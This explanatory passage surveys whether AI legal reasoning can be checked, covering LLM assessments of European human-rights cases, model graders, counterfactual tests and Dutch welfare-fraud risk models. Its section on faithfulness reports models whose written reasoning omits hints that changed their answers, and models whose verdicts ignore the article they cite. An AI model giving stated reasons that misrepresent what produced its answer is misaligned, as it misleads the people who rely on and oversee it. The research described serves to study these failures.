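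Bex and Prakken (2021) argue in *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?* that if judges used such predictions themselves, they might make fewer errors in the long run, but only with major technical advances and a change in legal thinking, from doing justice in each case to making fewer mistakes overall. They add that if a predictor offers a judge anything useful in a particular case, it is the explanation and not the prediction. A judge who sees only a prediction that the claim will fail learns only how similar claims have tended to end. If an explanation shows that the prediction depends on the word "represented", the judge knows to disregard it.

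## Language models that write out their legal reasoning

The networks described so far return only a decision, and researchers have to work out the reasons from weights, scores or changes in the output. A language model can write out its reasons, so a lawyer can grade them. But, as in the Dutch insolvency system, the written explanation may differ from the reasoning behind the decision.

### GPT-5.4 on freedom of expression

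In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, on recent cases from the European Court of Human Rights. All the cases concerned Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. The court has a standard test for these cases:

1. Did the state interfere with the applicant's freedom of expression?
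2. Did the interference have a basis in national law?
3. Did it pursue one of the aims listed in the article, such as public safety?
4. Was it necessary in a democratic society?

The state violates the article if there was an interference and the answer to at least one of the other questions is no. Otherwise, there is no violation.

GPT-5.4 received the court's published account of the facts and the relevant national law, and a list of the precedents the court had cited. It had to write an assessment and predict whether the court had found a violation. The researchers tried three prompts. A basic prompt left out the four steps, and an expert prompt gave them as a legal expert had described them. With a guide prompt, the model worked out its own strategy from the court's official guide to Article 10 and applied it.

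Three senior law students, supervised by an expert, graded the model's assessments of 22 cases with the court's own reasoning in front of them. They recorded whether each step was present and rated from 1 to 5 how comprehensively the model had carried it out.

| Prompt | Steps present | Comprehensiveness (out of 5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 96% | 3.95 | 0.82 |
| Expert | 100% | 4.45 | 0.77 |
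| Guide | 99% | 4.22 | 0.77 |
| Always predicting a violation | – | – | 0.77 |

The expert prompt raised the students' marks for comprehensiveness by half a point, but accuracy fell to the level of always predicting a violation. The marks averaged 4.27 when the prediction was right and 4.20 when it was wrong, so they were almost no help in telling whether the model agreed with the court.

The difference in accuracy means very little because it comes from a single case: 0.82 is 18 out of 22, and 0.77 is 17. A score of 17 out of 22 is compatible with a long-run accuracy anywhere from about 57% to 90%. The court had found no violation in only five of the cases, so the study offered little test of whether the model could recognise such cases. About half the cases were also public before GPT-5.4's training cutoff. The study therefore can't establish that better reasoning leaves accuracy unchanged,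 but it does give an example in which choosing a prompt by accuracy would not have picked out the one with the best-graded reasoning.

The improvement in comprehensiveness is also a little uncertain. The expert prompt listed the same four steps that the students were looking for, so some of the gain may come from a more familiar layout. The published prompt also has the last step backwards, with an instruction to predict a violation if the interference was necessary. A model that reasoned correctly and then followed this instruction would have been wrong about nearly every case that reached the last step. Either GPT-5.4 did not follow the instruction or the mistake is only in the published version.

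In one case, a Turkish prison had withheld pages printed from the internet that a prisoner's family had sent him. With the expert prompt, GPT-5.4 wrote that the facts strongly supported a finding that the interference was unlawful. That finding would have settled the case in the prisoner's favour, yet the model moved on to the later steps. The court treated the interference as lawful because the parties did not dispute its lawfulness, which the model could not have known. The court also accepted that staff could not reasonably check large numbers of printouts for hidden messages. GPT-5.4 missed this point, and the students gave it 2 out of 5 on necessity.

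The students could grade only GPT-5.4's written assessments, because OpenAI does not release the internal reasoning that the model produced before writing each one. On average, this reasoning was longer than the assessment itself. Raina and colleagues compare it to a student's notes during an exam, and warn that the stated reasons may not be what produced the decision.

GPT-5.4 is no longer among the strongest models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before the study was finished, and later released GPT-6 Astra, which found the planted flaws in the stroke predictors. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do.

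### Models as graders

Grading by lawyers is slow, so many researchers have other language models do it. Raina and colleagues gave the same assessments to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. These models ranked the three prompts in the same order as the students, but their comprehensiveness scores on individual cases correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 to 0.33, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The models agreed with one another more than the students did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 compared with 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

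Raina and colleagues conclude that the model graders shared a pattern of their own and cannot replace people. But the students' marks may explain much of the weak correlation. Most marks were 4 or 5, and the students were usually within a point of each other but hardly agreed on which answers deserved the higher mark. If 0.09 is roughly the reliability of one student's marks, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.23. Even an ideal grader would then correlate with that average at only about 0.48, so GPT-5.5's 0.33 is not especially bad.

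Model graders did better when the answers varied more in quality. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on German law exam cases with solutions written by experts. Students in these exams must state the relevant rule, define its terms, apply each one to the facts and draw a conclusion. On 45 solutions written by people, models or both together, the main model grader's scores correlated at 0.76 with the human grades. On 581 published exam cases, the grader gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 average scores of 59 to 62 out of 100 and passed 76% to 83% of their answers. *AppellateGen* (2026) reports correlations of 0.45 to 0.77 between a model grader and four legal experts on appeal cases.

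In *Magis-Bench* (2026), four models ranked the systems they graded in almost exactly the same order. Such agreement does not show that lawyers would agree with the models, because the models could all have missed the same faults.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible blind spot of this kind. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council and 26 language models graded 15 exam answers. On two of the three questions, the examiners agreed closely, and so did the models. The other question depended on an exception that protects people who deal with a company in good faith. Some answers reached the correct conclusion but did not cite the exception. Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2.

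The examiners disagreed about how much credit a correct decision deserves without its decisive legal ground, and the official grading rules do not cover this. Of the 26 models, 22 gave marks in or near the range of the two generous examiners, and none consistently matched the strict one. Developers often choose a model grader because it agrees with most of the human graders. Doing so here would have excluded the strict examiner's view that a right answer without its legal ground deserves almost no credit, which is close to Bench-Capon's concern.

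### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it correctly describes what produced the model's answer. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the answer has to depend on the written steps, and the text must not leave out anything important. Faithful reasoning can still be legally wrong, because a model may accurately report a faulty inference.

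A common test is to put a hint such as "the answer is C" in the question. If the model changes its answer to C, researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In a 2025 experiment that Barez and colleagues summarise, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Researchers don't need an expert's view of the correct reasoning for this test, because they know what they inserted. Barez and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that the test can overstate unfaithfulness, but they consider any notable amount dangerous.

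Other evidence is more favourable. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than others, although it used only one kind of hint. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' explanations help people predict their behaviour, and criticises hint tests for varying only one thing. Reasoning also tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer, according to work cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). A model may need its reasoning for a long calculation, but it could predict a violation of Article 10 without going through the four steps, since most of the cases end in a violation.

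### Same facts, different article

In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested whether language models' legal verdicts depend on the rule the models cite. In the main experiment, they gave a model the facts of a case from the European Court of Human Rights and asked whether the state had violated Article 8, which protects private and family life. They prompted the model to reason step by step, name the article it relied on and finish with a verdict. They then gave it the same facts but asked about Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment.

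Suppose prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without consent. This may well violate Article 8, but it does not obviously amount to inhuman treatment. A model that uses the article in its reasoning should be able to give different verdicts on the two claims.

The same verdict can be correct for both articles, because a state can violate both or neither. The researchers therefore also used 30 cases in which the court had found a violation of exactly one of the two. A model that applied both articles correctly would change its verdict in all of these. As a further check, they reworded the question without changing the article, to see how often the verdict changed for no legal reason. The table gives percentages for five models, and each percentage is based on about 30 cases.

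| Model | Named Article 8 when asked about it | Verdict changed when question reworded | Verdict changed with the article, ordinary sample | Verdict changed with the article, correct verdicts differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 13.8 | 33.3 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100 | 13.8 | 31.0 | 51.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 23.3 | 58.6 | 53.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 80 | 14.8 | 40.7 | 21.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100 | 16.7 | 36.7 | 43.3 |

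Four of the five models always named the article, as the prompt required. Yet when the correct verdicts for the two articles differed, the five models gave the same verdict for both between 47% and 79% of the time. That a model names an article in its reasoning is therefore weak evidence that its verdict depended on that article.

The test does not distinguish a model that ignores an article from one that misapplies it. Suppose a model considers each article separately, is right 70% of the time and makes unrelated mistakes. It would give different verdicts in 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of the cases where the verdicts should differ. Llama-3.1-8B was right in about 69% of the ordinary Article 8 cases it answered, so ordinary mistakes could nearly explain why it changed its verdict in 53% of cases. They are a less likely explanation for Qwen3-8B, which was right 89% of the time. By the same calculation,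 it should have changed its verdict in about 80% of cases, but it did so in only 48%.

These are small models by current standards. A larger one, Llama-3.3-70B, changed its verdict in 40% of the ordinary human rights cases, no better than some of the small models. The figure was 77% in a similar test that asked about the subject of US Supreme Court cases. Sadhu and colleagues did not test the strongest commercial models, so their results do not show how often those models' verdicts depend on the rules they cite.

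In another test, the researchers replaced the name of a cited US precedent with "Doe v. Roe", and the models changed their answer in at most 22% of cases. This is less worrying, because a precedent's name is not itself a reason, and the rest of the text may have contained everything the models needed.

### Changing a decisive fact

Researchers can also keep the legal question the same and change the facts. *Position* (2026) describes one version, in which they alter the factors that are decisive according to the model's reasoning and check whether the answer changes as that reasoning implies. In another version, a lawyer alters a fact that is decisive under the law, much as Bench-Capon varied a claimant's age.

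In *JPO*, Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the lawyer's version to test Juris Policy Optimization, a method for training models to predict Chinese criminal judgments. The model writes out the key facts, the relevant articles of the criminal code, the charge and the sentence. It first learns from examples written by a larger model. Further training rewards it for correct results, for completing every step and for steps that fit together.

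Collaborators with legal training changed one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the quantity of drugs or the severity of an injury. The model's cited article, charge or sentence changed in the direction the law requires in 43% of cases before the special training, 61% after training on the examples, and 83% after the full method. The model trained only on examples had a macro-F1 of 0.87 for the charge, on a scale where 1 is perfect, yet it failed to respond correctly to 39% of the changes.

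How the larger model wrote the examples also mattered. It had the real judgment in each case, and the researchers sometimes let it work backwards from the verdict. After the full training on those examples, the smaller model responded correctly to only 60% of the changes, compared with 83% when the larger model had to reason forwards from the facts. Its score for predicting the sentence was only slightly lower, at 0.522 compared with 0.551, so that score alone would not have shown most of the difference.

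The 83% is better evidence that the decision responds to the facts than that the written steps drive it, since a model that wrote no reasons could pass the same test. Kang and colleagues take it as evidence for the second claim, but testing that claim would require changing the steps themselves and seeing whether the decision changes. Edited cases can also be inconsistent if related details stay the same. If the injury becomes "serious" but the text still describes a bruise, a model may have a good reason to disregard the change.

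A model can also learn to recognise the edits. Wang, Tian and colleagues (*PROSE*, 2026) assembled 11,478 pairs of Chinese criminal cases. The facts establish the charge in one case of each pair, but not in the other, where a condition has been changed. The models answered whether the charge was established, but gave no reasons. After training on such pairs, two models were right about 99% of the time on new ones.

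The researchers then took cases from other collections and removed some of the evidence, sometimes leaving only the accusation. The trained models still found the charge established in 94% to 97% of the cases with insufficient evidence. Their overall accuracy was about 50%, the same as they would have scored by always convicting. Wang, Tian and colleagues suspect that the models had learned a shortcut specific to how the pairs were constructed.

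The same could happen to any system trained on cases that differ in one condition. Such training greatly improved the rationale of the pension networks, but the same kind of program generated both their training claims and their test claims. Wang, Tian and colleagues also developed a method that adjusts a small part of a model and tries to preserve its correct convictions. The adjusted models scored lower on new pairs, at 91% and 87%, but wrongly convicted in only about half of the cases with insufficient evidence.

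### Standards that existed before the answer

A fluent answer can persuade a grader who has no fixed idea of what it should contain, so it matters whether a study's grading standard existed before anyone saw the model's answer.

| Study | Standard | Did it exist before the model's answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Raina and colleagues | The court's reasoning and its four-step test | Yes, but the students chose the marks afterwards |
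| Nagl and colleagues | Expert solutions and grading criteria | Yes, but the graders chose the marks afterwards |
| Akarajaradwong and colleagues | Examiners' model answers and official grading rules | Yes, except on how to mark a missing legal ground |
| Hint experiment | The hint that researchers inserted | Yes |
| Sadhu and colleagues | The court's finding on each article | Yes |
| Kang and colleagues | The change that the law requires after an edit | Yes |
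| Wang, Tian and colleagues | Labels on edited cases, with a sample inspected by lawyers | Yes |

The Thai examiners wrote their model answers before the exam, but they still had to decide during grading how much an incomplete answer was worth. A standard set in advance can also be unfair to the language model. In the Turkish prison case, the court's reasoning relied on the parties' submissions, which GPT-5.4 had not received.

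The same reasoning can also pass one standard and fail another. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, relabelled a set of questions about contracts according to whether each conclusion follows by strict logic. They found that many inferences a lawyer would accept follow only with unstated assumptions. A model that makes such an inference fails the logical standard, although its reasons may be acceptable in law.

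## Welfare fraud models in use, where no correct rule was written down

Statutes list the conditions for a benefit but not the characteristics that make a recipient worth investigating. Several Dutch agencies have nevertheless used models to choose whom to investigate. The models give each person a risk score, which ranks people by the estimated likelihood of an irregularity, such as unreported income or a false address.

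A person can be legally entitled to a benefit and still be treated as a fraud risk. Dutch students who live away from their parents can receive a grant that is about €200 a month larger. A student who lives with a brother or an aunt is legally entitled to it, but DutchNews.nl (2024) reported that the student finance agency regarded living with relatives as a potential risk. The law settled whether such a student should get the money, but not whether an inspector should visit.

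Bench-Capon's networks received every fact that the pension rule needed. A fraud model has only clues, because the decisive fact, such as an unreported job, is what the investigation is supposed to uncover. After the investigation, an official can apply the statute to the facts found and determine whether the model's prediction was right. But the official cannot use the statute to judge whether the clues were acceptable reasons for suspicion.

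### How Rotterdam ranked its welfare recipients

Rotterdam has about 30,000 welfare recipients and must periodically check that they are still entitled to the money. From 2017, it chose some of them for checks using a model it had developed with the consulting firm Accenture. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and its code after nearly two years of requests, as it describes in *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it*. The city refused to release the training data but accidentally included them in the source code of some charts.

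The model was a gradient boosting machine, not a neural network. It consisted of 500 decision trees, each of which checked up to nine conditions, such as whether the person was a woman, and produced a number. The training program built the trees one after another, each to correct mistakes left by the earlier ones, and the model combined their numbers into a score between 0 and 1. Anyone can read a single condition, but 500 trees can contain as many as 4,500 of them, and the rule they amount to is no easier to see than the rule in a network's weights.

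Each year, the city investigated about 1,000 of the recipients with the highest scores. An official then decided whether each person was still entitled to benefits. Selection could still have serious consequences. Some investigations included home visits, in which inspectors reportedly searched through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors led to benefit cuts and large repayment demands.

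The model used 315 features, including age, gender, neighbourhood and the length of a person's relationships. Some features recorded caseworkers' subjective assessments, including comments on physical appearance. About 20 concerned language. One of these was a numerical code for the language each recipient spoke. Many people had the code 0, and they were overrepresented among the high scores. The city admitted that it did not know what this code meant, so nobody could judge whether it was a good reason for suspicion.

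### Training cases that staff had chosen

The model learned from past investigations, in which officials had recorded whether they found an irregularity. Irregularities included honest mistakes as well as deliberate fraud. The city had chosen some of the cases at random. Others came from anonymous tips, investigations of whole groups, and the model's own earlier selections.

The resulting training data was not representative of the city's recipients. About half the people in it had an irregularity, compared with about 21% in a random sample. Age had by far the most influence on the score, and younger people scored higher, but the data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative set would have included about 880.

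Lighthouse Reports explains how such choices can teach a model something false. Suppose that 20% of men and 20% of women have an irregularity. The city investigates 1,000 men at random and finds 200 irregularities. It investigates 1,000 women after tips that are right half the time, and finds 500. A model trained on these 2,000 cases will rate women as riskier than men, although the true rates are equal.

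Testing the model on cases collected in the same way would not reveal the mistake. In the 2,000 cases, selecting only women would uncover irregularities 50% of the time, compared with 35% for selecting at random. Using gender would therefore appear to improve detection by more than 40%, but it would not improve detection among all the city's recipients.

Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model only 50% better than random selection at predicting fraud. If this means that the share of successful investigations rose by half from 21%, then 1,000 investigations would uncover about 315 irregularities instead of 210, and the other 685 people would have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who examined a graph of the model's performance for Lighthouse Reports, called it "essentially random guessing". The two assessments are compatible, because a model that ranks most people almost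 at random can still do somewhat better than chance among the people it scores highest.

Accuracy alone would have made the model look better. Irregularities occurred in 21% of cases, so a program that flagged nobody would have been 79% accurate. The model performed poorly, yet the city used it for about four years.

### Changing one fact about everyone

To find out what influenced the scores, the journalists made two copies of the training data. They changed everyone to a man in one copy and to a woman in the other, and left the other features unchanged. They compared how many people in each copy scored above the threshold for high risk. Bench-Capon had tested his networks in much the same way by varying age and sex.

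| Change to the data | Effect on the chance of a high-risk score |
|---|---|
| Woman instead of man | 1.25 times as likely |
| Language requirement not passed, instead of passed 720 days ago | More than 1.5 times |
| Poor instead of strong Dutch, across several features | 2.22 times |
| Migrant mother instead of single Dutch man, across many features | More than 5 times |

Changing one fact also separates its effect from the effects of facts that often occur with it. Parents were about 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the whole dataset. When the journalists changed the data so that everyone had one child, the share of high scores rose to only 1.09 times the normal level. Most of the difference therefore came from other features, such as having been in a relationship.

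These results are good evidence of how the model worked, but Bench-Capon could compare his graphs with the pension ages, while the journalists had no correct rule to compare their results with. They could not even check whether women or people with poor Dutch had more irregularities, because the city withheld the outcomes. Higher recorded rates would not have proved that they did, since officials might have checked these groups more often. Lighthouse Reports also acknowledges that some of the invented people were unrealistic, such as a person over 60 with a young child.

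There was at least a basis for objecting to the use of language. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had found that selecting people as high-risk because of their language is indirect discrimination by origin. This holds even if people with poor Dutch make more mistakes on their forms. Language would then improve the predictions but still be an unacceptable reason.

The city's official description is unreliable evidence of the model's reasons. According to the national Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients*, the model did not process information such as age or health status, but the files that Lighthouse Reports obtained show that age was the most important feature. The files are better evidence because they include the model itself.

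Sources also disagree about when the city stopped using the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the city suspended it in 2021, after finding bias that it could not remove. According to the Algorithm Register, its use ended in February 2022, and the city abandoned an improved version because it could not rule out bias related to nationality or origin.

### A partial standard, written afterwards

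After Rotterdam had stopped using the model, the foundation Algorithm Audit convened a commission to decide which features a city may use for such profiling. Its five members included Amsterdam's ombudsman, a city alderman and two academics. El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023), in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, set out the advice, which is not binding. They used eight criteria. Two count in favour of a feature:

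- It has a substantive connection with the purpose of the check.
- Its risks are manageable.

The other six count against it:

- The law prohibits its use.
- It is a proxy for a protected characteristic, such as origin.
- It is changeable, so old data may no longer apply.
- It is subjective.
- Its meaning is unclear.
- It has no substantive connection with the purpose.

The commission judged 17 of Rotterdam's features, accepting six and rejecting 11. The table gives examples for which the advice explains the reasoning.

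| Feature | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missing an appointment without notice | Accepted | It suggests that the person is not cooperating |
| Age | Accepted | Treating ages differently can be justified, as when cities exempt people over pension age from these checks |
| Neighbourhood, low literacy | Rejected | Both are proxies for origin |
| ADHD, visits to a psychologist | Rejected | The law may prohibit the use of mental health data |
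| Sector of work experience | Rejected | The job market changes from year to year |
| Assertiveness | Rejected | Nobody can establish it objectively |

The commission also ruled out caseworkers' free-text notes. The data recorded only whether a note existed, so praise and criticism would have counted equally.

This standard is less settled than a pension age. Lighthouse Reports treated the effect of age as a sign of bias, and the city's register entry listed age as information that can lead directly to discrimination, but the commission accepted it. The verdicts also depend on what the city does with the score. El Aazani and colleagues assumed that re-examination was a strict and stressful check, and they would allow more features if the city offered help with paperwork instead. Low literacy could then be a good reason to contact someone, even though the model and its accuracy would be the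 same.

The criteria also apply only to features, not to how a model combines them. Like other partial knowledge, they can show that a rationale is unacceptable but not that it is acceptable. A model restricted to the six accepted features could still treat perfect attendance at appointments as a sign of fraud, or combine several harmless facts into a proxy for origin.

The commission also wanted the selection to be explainable. An adequate explanation, in its example, would be that the city selected you because your age is between A and B and you have housing type C. For a model like Rotterdam's, the equivalent would be that a certain number of decision trees selected you because of your age and another number because of your housing. The commission considered this too complex to help anyone object, and advised cities to use simpler methods. It also recommended continuous random checks,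 whose results could show whether a profile was unfairly concentrating on one group.

### Five hazards and two partial remedies

Explanation tools might make it possible to keep the complex model and still meet such demands. In *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026) mapped how city staff, recipients and the model interacted in Rotterdam, identified five hazards, and considered whether the best imaginable explanation tools could reduce each one.

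| Hazard | Example | Could explanation tools reasonably reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Poor data | Subjective features or biased cases | No |
| Misinterpreted results | Staff cannot tell when to overrule the model | Yes |
| Lack of openness | Recipients do not learn that a model selected them | No |
| Ineffective complaints | A recipient cannot argue against the score | Yes |
| Imprecise feedback | The model selects someone again after a check found nothing wrong | No |

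The "no" answers have different causes. People who know the domain have to judge whether a feature is subjective or relevant. An agency can tell recipients by letter that a model selected them, without needing a tool. Someone whose circumstances have not changed may get the same high score every time, and an accurate explanation of that score would not prevent another investigation. A rule that staff must skip people they recently cleared would be simpler and more effective.

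Even the two favourable answers have difficulties. With 315 features, there are 49,455 possible pairs, so staff could examine only a small fraction of the ways features might interact. Researchers often recommend giving recipients counterfactual explanations, which describe changes to a person's data that would have led to a different result. When Buszydlik and colleagues applied one method of producing them to the Rotterdam model, some explanations involved changing as many as 70 features. Recipients could hardly use such a list to contest their selection or avoid being selected again.

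The count of two out of five is a judgement that depends on how Buszydlik and colleagues divided the hazards, and they acknowledge that another team might have divided them differently. They also worked from public documents because the city declined an interview. Their more general argument, which does not depend on the count, is that a tool describing a model's reasons cannot correct faults in how the city collects data, informs people or handles the results. A simpler model would not remove these faults either.

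### Amsterdam's attempt at a fairer model

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the city tried from the start to avoid many of Rotterdam's problems. Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer welfare applications but find more that deserved rejection. Its model used only 15 features, none of which directly recorded gender or ethnic background. The model was an explainable boosting machine, which is designed so that people can see how each feature affects the score.

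The model's target was still unclear. It predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted staff had applied subjectively. More than half the applications in the training data had the label, although staff normally flagged only about 7%.

The city also had to decide what fairness meant. These figures for its first model show why the choice mattered.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
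|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who did not need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse by the last, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in these data were recorded as worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. When such rates differ, an imperfect model generally cannot treat the groups equally by every measure.

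Amsterdam chose the second measure, so that mistaken investigations would burden each group equally. It then retrained the model, giving less weight to investigation-worthy applications from people with a non-Western nationality and more weight to their unproblematic ones. When the city tried the new model on earlier applications, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared.

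The improvement did not last in the city's pilot, which used the model to screen all new applications from June to August 2023. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, the opposite of the original bias. It also led to more investigations, which were about as likely to be justified as under the old process. The city abandoned the project in November 2023.

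Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, which could explain the extra investigations, but it has no clear explanation for the reversed bias. The city ran the journalists' tests itself because of privacy law, and it could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. The exact size of the changes is therefore somewhat uncertain.

Even so, the pilot is useful evidence about readable models. Staff could see how each of the 15 features affected the score, but they had no independent rule for how each feature should affect it. Reweighting changed whom the model flagged but added no knowledge of what makes an application wrong. A fairness measure tests how mistakes are distributed between groups, so a model could satisfy it for reasons that make no sense.

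### A formula that anyone could read

The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used a much simpler system from 2012 to 2023 to select students for checks on where they lived. It had no machine learning. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, give the whole formula:

risk score = education factor × (score for age and distance from parents + age adjustment)

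The education factor was 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational education and 0.8 for university. A student aged 21 who lived three kilometres from home scored 65 for age and distance. Multiplying this by the education factor, with the usual adjustment of zero, gave a risk score of 78 at the lowest vocational levels and 52 at university. Only the score of 78 counted as high risk, because the threshold was 60.

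A reader can check every step of this calculation, but Holstege and colleagues point out that the formula lacked a justification. Nothing in it shows why a vocational student should be considered 50% more suspicious than a university student of the same age who lives equally far from home.

DUO did not record students' origins, so Holstege and colleagues tested whether an auditor could find the bias without this information. Their program repeatedly divides students to find groups that the formula treats differently. It sorted 214,599 students from 2014 into three groups. The researchers then used aggregate figures from Statistics Netherlands to estimate how many students in each group had a non-European migration background.

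| Group | Typical members | Rated high risk | Non-European background (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | University students, mostly far from their parents | 3% | 10% |
| 2 | Students in higher professional education | 19% | 17% |
| 3 | More vocational students, closer to their parents | 50% | 41% |

The program pointed towards the students whom the formula disadvantaged. But it grouped students by education, age and distance, the same three facts that determined their scores, so it was almost bound to find groups with different scores. The evidence about students' origin came from Statistics Netherlands. Holstege and colleagues accept that the program cannot establish discrimination and that people with legal knowledge have to assess what it finds.

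The formula also shows why the commission's criteria can be hard to apply. Distance from parents is obviously connected to whether a student has really left home, which would count in favour of using it, but it is also a proxy for origin, which would count against using it. The criteria do not settle which consideration should prevail, and the commission itself thought that people had to weigh them separately for each feature.

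Outcomes gave little evidence of whether the formula was even effective, because DUO had reviewed only 3,179 of the 298,882 students in the data for 2014 and 2019. Most of its investigations were of students with high scores, so they revealed little about the other students. The recorded outcomes were not very reliable either. According to Cursor's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*, students won one in four court cases about repaying the grant.

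Unequal treatment also came from outside the formula. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that inspectors visited students of non-European descent more often even when their risk scores were low. An audit of the formula alone would not have revealed the cause of this difference.

The government apologised in 2024 and announced €61 million in compensation. DUO was to replace its risk profiles with random checks, which give every student the same chance of a visit. Random checks don't require a theory about who is likely to cheat, and an agency could use the results to test such a theory properly.

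### What European law requires

The Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, on the right to an explanation of an automated decision, began when a phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer must be able to understand which personal data the system used and how. It may be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrets must give the disputed information to a court or supervisory authority, which weighs the interests on both sides.

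DUO could easily have given such an explanation by telling the vocational student that their score would have been 52 instead of 78 if they had been at university. For Rotterdam's model, such an explanation might have involved 70 changes.

It is less certain that the right covers a risk score used only to select people for investigation. The strict rules on automated decisions apply to decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Arthur Cox's *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes a 2023 ruling on the credit agency SCHUFA, which held that a score can itself be such a decision if another party "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. A welfare recipient could argue that a city draws strongly on a ranking when it investigates the people at the top. The city could reply that an official decides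 about the benefit and that an invitation to an interview is not a significant effect.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. The duties cover areas such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. The Algorithm Register classifies Rotterdam's former model as high-risk. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that assess benefit eligibility, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

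Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affects them. The amended timetable, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, postpones only the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on the right before December 2027.

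The Act may not cover a formula like DUO's, because the recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. However, Holstege and colleagues list the Act among the laws that prohibit this type of profiling. Orrick reports that the amendment widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which could help auditors who do not know the origins of the people a system has scored.

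All these duties concern what an agency must disclose or document, while discrimination law comes closer to judging the rationale itself. If a seemingly neutral criterion puts people of a certain origin at a disadvantage, the agency must show that the criterion is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim, such as preventing improper payments. To show that it is appropriate, the agency would need evidence that it identifies irregularities better than chance, and to show that it is necessary, the agency would need evidence that no less harmful criterion would work. An agency that has mostly investigated people with high scores cannot provide this evidence, because it does not know what it would have found among everyone else.
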